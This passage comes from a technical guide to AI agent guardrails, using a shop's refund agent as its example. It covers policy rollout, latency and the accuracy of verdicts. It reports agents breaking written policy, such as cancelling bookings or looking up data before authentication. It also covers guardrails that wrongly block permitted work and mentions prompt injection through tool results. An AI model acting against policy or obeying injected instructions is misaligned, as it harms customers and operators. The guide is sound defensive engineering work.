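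Both companies had a reason to release fast, because attackers change their methods quickly and old detection rules miss the new ones. The refund limit is not urgent in that way, so the shop loses little by releasing it slowly.

### How long a small share takes

The shop first releases version 13 to a tenth of its customers. A fault that stops every refund appears on the first call. If a fault affects only refunds between 150 and 200 euros, about 7% of calls, the shop needs about 43 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the 3/*n* rule from the outage tests. That takes about four days, because a tenth of customers make about ten of the shop's 100 daily refunds. Finding a fault that affects 1% of calls takes about 300 calls, or a month.

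A large network collects that many calls in moments. A small company should use the first stage to catch crashes and gross errors, release the new version to half its customers after a few days, and rely on replay and log-only mode to catch rarer faults.

An operator that first releases a new policy version to a tenth of its traffic should choose that tenth by customer, for example with a hash of the customer number. If it assigned calls to engines at random instead, an agent whose 180-euro refund needs approval under version 13 might try again, reach an engine with version 12, and get the refund paid without approval. If a share *q* of engines has the new version, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches an old one is 1 − qᵏ. With 90% of engines updated and three attempts, that is still 27%.

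### Mixed versions and unfinished tasks

Engines also briefly run different versions during the final step, when the policy goes to all customers. In Open Policy Agent's sample configuration, each engine waits 10 to 20 seconds between downloads, so some will apply version 13 before others. The shop can accept that difference for a refund limit. If a rule must change everywhere at the same time, the enforcement point can hold the affected calls until every engine has reported the new version.

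Rules and their data can also get out of sync. When they come in separate bundles, Open Policy Agent doesn't guarantee which loads first, so version 13 of a rule might use a limit meant for version 12. Keeping a rule and its data in one bundle avoids this.

The same file can fail differently on different engine releases. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new proxy when its file failed. The new proxy returned errors, while the old one kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so customers who block bots turned away real people. The shop has to test version 13 on every engine release still in use and compare error rates for each combination of policy and engine version, because an overall average could hide a fault in one of them.

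A conversation that began under version 12 may still be open when version 13 is released, and the agent may already have promised the customer 180 euros. The shop can apply the new version at the next check, which breaks the promise, or let the conversation finish under the old one. For an ordinary change, finishing under the old version is kinder, but it needs a deadline of perhaps an hour. Otherwise somebody who hears of the change could start conversations beforehand and keep them going to avoid the new rules. A change that closes a security hole should apply to open conversations immediately.

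A new version may also be released while a refund is awaiting approval, since an employee may have two days to answer. The engine should check the refund again just before payment, under the version then in force and with the approval as one of the facts, because an approval given under version 12 doesn't cover a condition added in version 13.

### Emergency changes

If fraudsters find a way around the rules, the shop can't wait four days for evidence from a tenth of its customers, but a hurried change can cause an outage.

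Cloudflare (2025) describes a second outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the first. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly published vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with an emergency switch that reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. Doing so triggered an old programming error, which affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

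The shop should therefore prepare, test and sign its emergency policy in advance. A suitable policy holds every refund until a person reviews it. In an emergency, one on-call employee may release the policy alone, and a second reviews that decision the next morning. The shop should never use this route to loosen a rule, because a customer can wait a day for a refund.

Even an emergency release can go to one engine first for a few minutes. In the December outage, Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the change because of its alerts. The failure hit nearly every request with the affected setup, so a short trial on a few servers with that setup would probably have exposed it.

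Staff also need access when the usual login system is part of the failure. Cloudflare has since set up backup access for 18 important services, and it held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026.

### Going back after stored data has changed

Returning to version 12 restores the old rules but not the old data. Suppose version 13 has been live for a week and twenty refunds between 150 and 200 euros are waiting for approval. Version 12 doesn't require approval for them. If the agent submits them again while the first requests are still open, an employee might approve those too, and the customers could be refunded twice. The shop has to close each open request before the agent submits that refund again.

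Refunds that employees have already rejected are harder to handle. A customer whose 180-euro claim was rejected on its merits could ask again after the shop returns to version 12, which would allow the payment without human review. Version 12 has no rule that checks past rejections, so the shop should keep them in its database and have the enforcement point send repeated claims to a person.

Changing the format of a fact can also prevent a return to an earlier version. If the shop replaces the yes-or-no approval field with an approval number for version 13, version 12 will no longer recognise any approval and will refuse every refund above 200 euros. It is safer to add the number as a new field and keep filling the old one until the shop is sure it won't go back to version 12. Running version 12 on records written under version 13 shows whether the return still works.

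A release cannot recover money that the shop has already paid. The shop can, however, use the version field in the decision records to list every refund that version 13 allowed and review those that version 12 would have refused.

### Testing the release process

Product descriptions may not explain much about how policy versions are signed, released and withdrawn. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a guardrail built on Open Policy Agent that can limit refund amounts. The guardrail has "versioned, immutable policies", which means that nobody can edit a version after creating it. A buyer still has to find out whether engines verify signatures and whether a new version can go to only some customers at first.

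The tests below need a copy of the release system and one engine.

| Test | Action | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered bundle | Change the limit in signed version 13 from 150 to 1,500 without signing again; repeat with an extra file and with the signature removed | The engine keeps version 12 and reports a failure |
| Retired key | Sign a bundle with a key that the shop has withdrawn | The engine refuses the bundle |
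| Expired metadata | Move the client's clock past the expiry date | The client reports the expiry and a person gets an alert |
| Older version | Activate version 13, then offer the original release of version 12 | The engine keeps version 13 |
| Server unreachable | Cut off the download server and restart the engine | The engine loads version 13 from disk |
| Next update | After each refusal, offer a valid newer release | The engine installs it |

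Judging by its documented checks, Open Policy Agent used alone would fail the test with the older version. It would also accept a retired key until somebody removed it from the configuration, because those checks don't include an expiry date for keys.

Systems that use TUF still need these tests. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in TUF's Go implementation that let attackers force older software onto clients. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes a client that, after a snapshot rollback, couldn't install the next update until somebody cleared its cache. VMware outlines tests that check expiry dates by moving a client's clock forward by days.

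The tester times the return to version 12 by releasing a policy that refuses every refund and sending a 180-euro test refund to each engine every few seconds. They record when the first alert arrives, when somebody decides to go back, and when the last engine allows the refund again. The person on call shouldn't know the time of the test in advance, because the Cloudflare figures suggest that most of the delay in restoring the old version will come from people working out what is wrong. Finally, the tester restarts one engine without a connection to the download server to check that it loads version 12 from disk and not the faulty policy.

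## How fast a guardrail must be, and how to bound it

The refund agent has to wait for a verdict before every tool call, which also keeps the customer waiting. Whether the customer notices the delay depends on how long the rest of the step takes. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 needed 3.75 seconds per step without a guardrail. A 4-millisecond check would add about 0.1% to that time, and a 1.5-second check would add 40%.

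The shop can turn this into a budget. If a complicated complaint takes 30 tool calls and the shop accepts one extra second in total, each check can take 33 milliseconds on average. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, sets a relative limit: a check should take no longer than about as long as the tool call it guards, and always less time than a call to the model. An absolute budget is more useful for the shop, because the relative limit would rule out a ten-millisecond check on a one-millisecond lookup, even though no customer would notice the delay.

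### Where the time goes

The delay of one check has five parts:

t_check = t_intercept + t_transport + t_facts + t_evaluate + t_record

The enforcement point catches the call and converts it to the engine's format, the request travels to the engine and back, the guardrail fetches facts such as the fraud flag, the engine evaluates the policy, and the guardrail writes the decision record.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, timed three of these parts in a Python prototype with 256 policies on a developer's computer.

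| Part | Median | p95 |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the call to a standard form | 0.42 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Evaluating the policy | 0.94 ms | 4.35 ms |
| Writing the record | 0.71 ms | 3.18 ms |
| Whole check | 2.24 ms | 9.61 ms |

Recording took almost as long as evaluation. In the last row, the p95 for the whole check (9.61 milliseconds) is higher than the sum of the p95 values for its three parts (9.23 milliseconds). It should be lower, because a check that is slow in one part is usually not slow in the other two. This suggests that the total includes work outside the three parts. The prototype also handled 7,800 actions a minute, or one every 7.7 milliseconds, which is more than three times the median check time.

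Fatmi's prototype kept everything on one machine, so its figures don't include network delay. *ARACDE* (2026) measured the effect of that delay by connecting a MySQL database to a separate server running Cedar and adding artificial delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Each query slowed by roughly the added delay plus a nearly constant 5 to 7 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per call, network delay alone would therefore add 1.5 seconds to a 30-call task.

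Fetching facts can also take longer than evaluating the policy. An ordinary database read in the same experiments took 1.4 milliseconds. Reading the owner, the fraud flag and the approval one after the other would therefore take the shop about 4 milliseconds, whereas Cedar's engine can evaluate a small policy in a few thousandths of a millisecond. Reading all three at once saves most of that time. A cache saves more, but the shop should use it only for facts that don't change, such as the owner of an order.

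*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measures delay both at the server and in the agents' own program in a load test of FORGE, a guardrail whose rules can refer to everything that led up to a tool call. With 32 agents working on simulated airline bookings at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the server, including the wait for other requests and for the latest history. In the agents' program it took 0.72 milliseconds, which also includes interception, transport and competition for the Python interpreter. A buyer who saw only the server's figure would miss almost three quarters of the delay.

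Thirty-two agents are a light load because agents spend most of their time waiting for their models. The researchers captured 998 checks from 128 sessions, or about eight per session. An airline task with the same model took about 80 seconds, and at that pace 32 agents send roughly three checks a second. In a separate replay of the captured checks, the server sustained about 24,000 decisions a second. The replay used a warmed-up engine and a history that never changed, so it shows spare capacity but not how the engine performs while thousands of agents add to their histories.

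### Slow checks in a task of 30 calls

Slow checks matter even when the p99 is 15 milliseconds, because a task contains many checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the p99, the chance that at least one of *n* checks does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If each check instead has a 0.1% chance of timing out, again independently, the chance of at least one timeout is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Checks in the task | Tasks with a check slower than the p99 | Tasks with a timeout, at 0.1% per check |
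|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

In a fail-closed guardrail, a timeout becomes a refusal. About 3% of 30-call tasks would therefore meet a denial that no rule required.

The enforcement point can query the engine again before it refuses. Unlike repeating a refund, repeating a check is safe because it moves no money, provided the enforcement point discards a late answer to the first request. If the second attempt also has a 0.1% chance of timing out, independently of the first, only about 3 in 100,000 tasks are denied because of timeouts. In practice, timeouts often cluster, for instance while an engine restarts, and a second attempt half a second later is then likely to fail too. Clustering also means that fewer tasks have timeouts than the table predicts, but each affected task has several.

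For 99% of 30-call tasks to have no slow checks, about 99.97% of checks must be fast enough. The shop can't tell whether a guardrail meets that target from a product sheet that gives latencies only up to the p99.

### How many measurements a percentile needs

Measuring such a high percentile takes a large sample. The chance that the slowest of *n* independent measurements is at or above the true p99 is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of reaching the true percentile, the p95 takes 59 measurements, the p99 takes 299, and the 99.97th percentile takes about 10,000. These are minimums, since a stable estimate needs several values beyond the percentile.

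Some published figures come from far too few tests to bound a guardrail's slowest checks. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tests a guardrail for agents that run on a developer's own computer. It uses 14 cases and reports a mean of 0.198 milliseconds and a p95 of 0.745 milliseconds. The stated maximum is also 0.745 milliseconds, so the "p95" is just the slowest case. Even if the 14 cases were a random sample of real traffic, there would be a 49% chance that all of them were faster than the true p95. The slowest case was also the first in the list, so the program may still have been warming up. AgentWall's checks seem to take well under a millisecond, but how long the slowest ones take in normal use is still unknown.

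*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) calculates the p99 for each policy size from only 100 requests, so one or two chance interruptions determine the result. The p99 fell from 75 milliseconds with 500 rules to 54 milliseconds with 1,000, while the median rose as expected, from 2.4 to 3.1 milliseconds.

A percentile describes only past requests, however large the sample, and an attacker can send a request unlike any of them. A guaranteed bound has to hold for every request the guardrail accepts.

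### Bounds from the policy language

Cedar provides part of such a bound by omitting general loops, so every evaluation ends. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the language, states that evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the policy and its input. Comparing sets can make it grow with the square of that size. If a refund call lists the items to refund and a rule compares them with the items in the order, two lists of 10 need at most about 100 comparisons, but two lists of 10,000 could need 100 million. Even without loops, then, evaluation time has no fixed limit unless the input size does. The agent's model writes the refund list, so the enforcement point should reject any call that names more than, say, 100 items.

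Kubernetes builds this step into its rules for custom resources, which administrators write in the Common Expression Language (CEL). A CEL rule can loop only over the lists and maps it receives. When somebody saves a rule, Kubernetes uses the maximum sizes the administrator has declared for that data to estimate the most computation the rule could need, and rejects the rule if the estimate is too high. It also measures the computation while the rule runs and stops the rule with an error if it exceeds its limit. A shop that copies this design has to refuse the refund when the fraud rule runs too long, as it does for any other error in the rule.

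Rego allows more complicated searches. A Rego rule could look for three past refunds that together form a suspicious pattern. With 100 past refunds, it might have to try up to a million combinations. Cutler and colleagues say that typical policies run in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), but that the worst case is exponential. They also say that small changes to a rule can have a surprising effect on its speed. The policy writer therefore has to keep each rule simple, because Rego doesn't require rules to be simple.

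FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a query language between the two. Evaluation always ends if the number of facts is finite, and for a fixed policy the time grows polynomially with the number of facts. This lets FORGE trace which earlier messages influenced a payment, however long the chain. But facts accumulate as the agent works, so the upper bound on evaluation time rises during a task. The rules can also call outside functions, including classifiers, and Datalog's guarantee doesn't cover the time those take.

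A limit on the number of computing steps is not a limit on waiting time, because the request may be stuck in a queue. The *ARACDE* experiments overloaded a Cedar server to find its capacity:

| Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | p99 below 15 ms |
| 1,200 | Median of 1,044 ms, no failures |
| Above 1,400 | 10.5% failures; p95 and p99 of successful requests between 22 and 25 s |

The delay came from requests waiting in the queue, even though every one of those evaluations was guaranteed to end. If a server can handle 1,100 requests a second and 1,200 arrive, the queue grows by 100 a second, and after ten seconds a new request waits almost a second. The median delay at 1,200 requests a second therefore probably also depends on how long the test ran.

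Only a deadline at the enforcement point limits the customer's wait, and it should cover the whole check. If interception, transport, fact gathering, evaluation and recording each have their own one-second timeout, a single check can take five seconds. With one deadline of 250 milliseconds, 30 checks can add at most 7.5 seconds, or 15 if the enforcement point retries each check once. A shorter deadline lowers that limit but causes more valid refunds to be refused, so the shop should choose the deadline from measurements of its own traffic.

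### How much the choice of engine matters

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an engine that bases its decisions on the relationships between users and resources. For each data point, they sent 100,000 random requests to each engine. The following times are for a document-sharing application, first with 5 and then with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders. A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond.

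| Engine | Median, 5 of each | Median, 50 of each | p99, 5 of each | p99, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 µs | 5 µs | under 10 µs | under 10 µs |
| OpenFGA | 89 µs | 219 µs | 283 µs | 3,012 µs |
| Rego | 76 µs | 676 µs | 391 µs | 1,933 µs |

Across three applications, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego at the median and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, chose the applications, which all depend on nested groups. Cedar has a built-in operation for nested groups, but the Rego policies had to search them on each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the group data in advance would make Rego much faster. They also kept all data in memory and excluded HTTP processing.

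These results are for old versions of Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which have both had major releases since. *ARACDE* still quotes the same ratios in 2026 and adds no comparison of its own. The exact ratio matters little for the refund agent, because the gap between 5 and 676 microseconds adds up to about 20 milliseconds over 30 checks, less than one trip to an engine 50 milliseconds away. It matters more to a company whose engine handles thousands of requests a second, because a faster engine needs fewer servers.

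### The delay of model-based guardrails

A language model produces its answer token by token, so a guardrail that explains its verdict usually takes longer than one that returns a single word. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that outputs one token, allow or block. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes a model that also writes a reason and, where necessary, a question for the person in charge. The paper compares this model with Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, on the same graphics processor. *StepGuard* (2026) reports figures for a guard that checks every call on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents.

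| Guardrail | Tokens per verdict | Time per check | Added to 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | 1 | 19–25 ms (median) | 0.6–0.8 s |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3 | 0.15 s | 4.5 s |
| StepGuard | 196 | 0.60 s | 18 s |
| Safety Sentry | 78 | 1.57 s | 47 s |

The last column is 30 times the time per check. This figure is probably too low for Persona Guardrail, whose slowest checks take several times the median. StepGuard produced more text than Safety Sentry in less time, so the time per check depends on the model and the hardware as well as the length of the answer.

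Only Persona Guardrail could fit within the shop's one-second limit. On a single processor, its p99 latency rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second to 104 milliseconds at 50, excluding the network and the surrounding application. StepGuard's overhead looks smaller in its own evaluation, at 7% of task time, because those tasks averaged only 4.2 checks.

The shop can send only some calls to a model. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a model judge that reviews only calls that change data. Depending on the prompt, the judge added an average of 0.69 or 0.91 model calls per conversation, and never more than six. If 2 of the shop's 30 calls are refunds and the other 28 are lookups that the rule engine can handle alone, Safety Sentry would add about 3 seconds instead of 47. The ownership rule must still cover the lookups.

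A guardrail can also use a model once to write rules, then rely on those rules. *VIGIL* (2026) takes 4.38 seconds for a whole run, and 92.5% of that is the single model call that writes the rules. The rest is a deterministic check, and the total stays about the same for longer runs. Storing the rules for reuse would remove most of the delay and let someone review them before use. SARC similarly recommends that when a check needs a model's judgement, developers train a small classifier or write a rule that reproduces it.

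A model judge also needs a cap on the length of its answer. If the judge reaches the cap before stating a verdict, the enforcement point should treat the verdict as missing.

### A fair speed test

The shop should measure the time from when the agent proposes a call to when the tool may start, using its real database and network. It should also time a guardrail that does nothing, so that it can subtract the delay of the test program itself. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 repetitions per condition. The do-nothing guardrail took 12 microseconds on average, and a filter that searches text for sensitive data took 241. The shop needs more than one run, because the average can vary between runs. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), five separate processes each performed the same policy operation 1,000 times after a warm-up, and the slowest process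 averaged almost 50% longer than the fastest.

The test policy should be as large as the real one, with a second version ten times larger to allow for growth. UPA's engine reads its rules one by one, and the test deliberately put the matching rule last. The median rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 rules to 17 with 5,000. The Cedar server in *ARACDE* took 1.6 milliseconds with 10 policies and the same with 10,000, because an index lets Cedar skip policies that can't apply. If all 10,000 policies concerned refunds, the index might not help the shop much, so the test should use the shop's own mix of rules. (*ARACDE* blames garbage collection in Rust for the slowest of these requests, but Rust has no garbage collector, so the cause is still open.)

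The shop should measure cold starts separately by restarting the engine many times and recording the first check after each restart. Averaging a few slow first checks with thousands of warm ones would hide them. In the UPA tests, a plugin that finds personal data added 2.4 seconds on average. Running it with a second plugin took less time than running it alone, which makes no sense unless start-up or the order of the tests distorted the results. The paper calls this result preliminary.

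A load test has to send requests at a fixed rate, whether or not earlier ones have finished. If the test program waits for each reply, it slows down along with the engine and never builds up a queue. The reported time must include waiting. With 100 simultaneous requests, UPA's engine finished 236 a second at a reported average of 4 milliseconds each. At that rate, each request spends an average of 100/236 seconds in the system, or about 420 milliseconds, so the 4 milliseconds can only be the evaluation itself. The results also need a separate column for failed requests. When *ARACDE*'s server began to fail, its median response time fell sharply because refused connections return faster than real answers.

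The inputs should include the largest calls the enforcement point accepts, the longest history a task can build up, and many calls that the guardrail will refuse. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules inside the operating system, measured an overhead of 3 to 69 microseconds for starting a program while 100 rules were active, but only in runs where no rule was broken. A refusal may take longer, because the guardrail has to write a reason for the agent and perhaps alert someone.

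The test has to run with recording on and each record written to disk before the refund proceeds, because durable records had a large effect on throughput in Xu's trials. The shop can then set its deadline above the 99.97th percentile of the time the complete check takes at its busiest hour, and repeat the test with every new engine release.

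## Whether the verdicts are right and what they do to the agent's work

A guardrail can answer within its deadline and still be wrong. A missed violation is a forbidden call that it allows, such as a refund on a flagged order. A wrongful block is a permitted call that it stops, such as the 150-euro refund for the broken kettle on a clean order. Both errors affect what the agent gets done, so the shop also needs to know the agent's task success, the share of conversations that end with the right result, which for some customers is a refusal.

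### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 50 break a rule. The guardrail blocks 95% of those 50 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On average, that gives:

| | Forbidden calls | Permitted calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 47.5 | 99.5 | 147 |
| Allowed | 2.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,853 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The guardrail decides 98.98% of calls correctly. A guardrail that allowed everything would reach 99.5%, because it would be wrong only on the 50 violations. If the shop considered accuracy alone, it would switch its guardrail off and let through 20 times as many forbidden calls.

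An employee who reviews the blocks gets a very different impression, because only about 32% of them are right. That share depends on how common violations are:

share of blocks that are right = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·w)

Here *b* is the share of calls that are forbidden (the base rate), *c* the share of forbidden calls that the guardrail blocks, and *w* the share of permitted calls that it blocks. Catching all 50 violations would raise the share of blocks that are right only to 33%, while halving the wrongful blocks would raise it to 49%. In a test where half the calls are forbidden, the same guardrail would be right in 99% of its blocks, so a figure from such a test is a poor guide to ordinary refunds.

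Missed violations are much harder to find than wrongful blocks. A reviewer can find every wrongful block by checking all 147 blocks, but has to read about 3,900 randomly chosen allowed calls to find one missed violation. To measure misses, the shop has to send its own forbidden calls to a test system.

The rate of wrongful blocks also depends on whether it is counted per call or per task. By the same calculation as for slow checks, wrongly blocking 1% of permitted calls affects 26% of tasks with 30 such calls. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that catch most attacks but fire on 29.3% of harmless runs. In runs of 30 calls, a rate of 1.2% per call would produce that figure.

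### Trading one error for the other

When a model scores each call, the shop chooses the score above which the guardrail blocks. A lower threshold stops more violations but also more permitted calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics to describe the best possible tradeoff. For a given rate of wrongful blocks, a guardrail misses the fewest violations if it blocks the calls whose features are most common among violations relative to permitted calls. This holds only if blocks don't change what the agent proposes next. A rule engine has no threshold, but whoever writes its rules makes a similar choice in deciding how broad they should be.

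*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two classifiers that decide which permissions an agent gets for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given only a few examples, did so in 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. Only Haiku could let more than 84% of tasks finish without help. If a company could accept a lower rate, some RoBERTa setting matched or exceeded Haiku's rate and left less risk.

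### Task success with and without FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tests how FORGE, whose speed the previous section covers, affects whole tasks on τ²-bench. Three models, all since superseded, each attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with enforcement and four times without. That makes 656 trials per model in each condition, or 1,968 across the three models. The agents had the written policy in their prompt either way, so any difference in results comes from enforcement alone.

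| Tasks | Model | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four trials succeed, without | All four trials succeed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
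| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

Blocking an action can raise task success because τ²-bench compares the final database with the correct one. If an agent cancels a booking against policy, the database is wrong and the task fails. If FORGE blocks the cancellation, the agent can still reach the right result, even if that means refusing the customer's request.

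FORGE denied at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials and 131 of the 1,368 retail trials. The agent still completed the task in 76.5% of the airline trials with a denial and 82.4% of the retail ones. To find out whether the denials caused the gain, the researchers grouped the task-model pairs by whether FORGE had denied a call in any of the pair's four trials.

| Tasks | Did FORGE deny a call? | Combinations | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
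|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Yes | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline | No | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail | No | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The whole airline gain came from the 33 combinations in which FORGE intervened, which is strong evidence that the denials caused it. FORGE denied calls in only two of Gemini's 50 airline tasks, and success rose in those two. Gemini's lower airline scores came from tasks where FORGE did not intervene, so chance alone can lower the share of tasks with four successes by 8 percentage points.

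An agent can complete a task and still violate policy. In 17 of the unguarded retail trials, the agent looked up products before it had authenticated the customer, and 13 of those trials still got full marks. Both written policies allow only one tool call at a time. Agents broke that rule in about a third of the airline turns in which they called tools, and neither the benchmark nor FORGE checked for this.

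Yu and colleagues therefore also count "safe completion", which excludes successes that broke one of their encoded rules. Their guardrail raised ordinary task success on the airline tasks but not on the retail ones. For safe completion, the retail result depends on a policy clause that can be read two ways. Safe completion rose significantly if the customer must confirm each change separately, but stayed flat if one confirmation can cover several changes.

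The gains don't extend to every guardrail and model. When Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard, the success rate was 72.7% without the guardrail and 70.9% when refusals came with a reason, a difference that chance could explain. When refusals gave no reason, the rate fell to 68.9%, which chance is unlikely to explain. With reasons included, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model to a loss of 6.5 for a larger one.

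FORGE itself reduced task success on AgentDojo, where the researchers used its policies for a different purpose, to stop attackers who hide instructions in tool results. All four configurations below also repeated the user's request after each batch of results.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model preselects the allowed tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
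| FORGE checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE forbids consequential actions after the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

With the strictest policy, the agent completed 29 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than with the next strictest, while the attack rate fell by 0.3 points, about as much as it varies between repeated runs. The shop could not use this policy, because a customer's complaint is untrusted text and the agent could never pay a refund after reading one.

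### When checks before an action help, and when they don't

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the failures that a guardrail can turn into successes. Many tools in the airline tasks accept any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 78% of failures left incorrect data in the database without an error message, so neither the agent nor its operator was alerted.

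One study added four deterministic checks that read the database before a change: whether the customer may cancel, whether a baggage charge is right, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read the record. Over 250 trials, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 trials and new random seeds, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five original trials rose from 8% to 26%.

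In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Across several settings with two models, the agent solved the task in 16 of 16 trials with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the checks use the database, which doesn't change with the customer's story.

The researchers also audited each check, and a fifth they had tried but left out of the main set. They counted a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the same call. This may count too many blocks as right, since a call can be permitted without being part of that solution.

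| Check | Blocks | Right | Wrongful | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation is allowed | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Agent has read the record | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage charge is right | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic-economy rules (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

About 80% of blocks across all five checks were right, but the baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, so the shop should count right and wrong blocks separately for each rule. The last column is less reliable. Removing the passenger check raised success by 4 points even though all nine of its blocks were right, so changes of that size may well be due to chance.

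Reddy and colleagues found several conditions under which checks didn't help:

- **The tool already enforces the rule.** On eight retail tasks, whose tools reject many forbidden calls themselves, success went from 40 to 37 of 64 trials. Much of the loss came from a faulty check that blocked corrected attempts.
- **The agent makes other kinds of mistakes.** On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, the check never blocked anything in 200 cases, and success barely changed.
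- **The agent can't recover.** In one airline task the agent ran into the same refusal again and again, and failed all five trials.

The checks are still needed with a better model. With GPT-5.2, the same four checks raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the uncertainty range for the gain runs from almost zero to 21 points. FORGE, using independently written rules, raised the same model's success rate on airline tasks by 14.5 points. Two teams found gains of similar size, which is better evidence than either result alone.

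### Guardrails against ordinary mistakes

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails that look for mistakes in the agent's work instead of forbidden actions. Its 580 scenarios cover six fields, including customer service and finance. One guardrail checks that a tool call's arguments are complete and make sense, another looks for a required tool the agent has skipped, and a third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, performs all three checks at once before each step. If any check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to two more attempts. If those also fail, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

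Without the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 it had failed (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed (0.5%). Some results change whenever an agent runs again, but chance alone would produce about as many new failures as new passes, so it can't explain much of the difference between 30 and 2. Across six models, the guardrails added 2.8 to 7.7 points, compared with −0.3 to 5.5 for safety instructions in the prompt.

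The 0.5% that Naik and colleagues call a false positive rate counts scenarios that ended badly, so it leaves out wrongful blocks that the agent got around. The 30 repaired scenarios shouldn't be counted as prevented violations, because most of the failures were skipped, repeated or badly chosen tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour a guardrail that runs on the same model. The researchers compared the grading with human judgement in 60 cases, and the two agreed in 56.

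### Counting an approval request as a success

When a guardrail can return more than two verdicts, "blocked" and "allowed" don't cover every result. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead counts interventions, meaning every verdict other than an unrestricted allow. Its unsafe intervention rate is the share of forbidden actions that receive an intervention, and its false intervention rate is the share of permitted actions that do.

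| Measure | Roles and allowed tools only | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe intervention rate | 67.1% (565 of 842) | 94.8% (798 of 842) |
| False intervention rate | 2.1% (23 of 1,094) | 4.2% (46 of 1,094) |
| Task completion | 90.7% | 86.9% |

The 798 interventions were 619 denials, 121 approval requests and 58 cases in which the system made the agent save its work before its budget ran out. Tripathi and colleagues state that an intervention need not be a final refusal. But an approval request stops a forbidden action only if the person says no. If people approved all 121 requests, the system would have stopped or redirected 677 of the 842 forbidden actions, or 80%. Denials alone account for 73.5% of the forbidden actions, and the paper's sample code for the measure counts only denials.

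According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate for dangerous ones may be lower. Even so, a guardrail could score 100% on unsafe interventions by asking a person about every action, and a tired employee might then approve most of them.

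The measure can also make a guardrail look worse than it is. The shop's policy requires approval for a 600-euro refund, so asking is the right verdict there and not an interruption. The shop can avoid both distortions by recording the verdict it expects for each test call:

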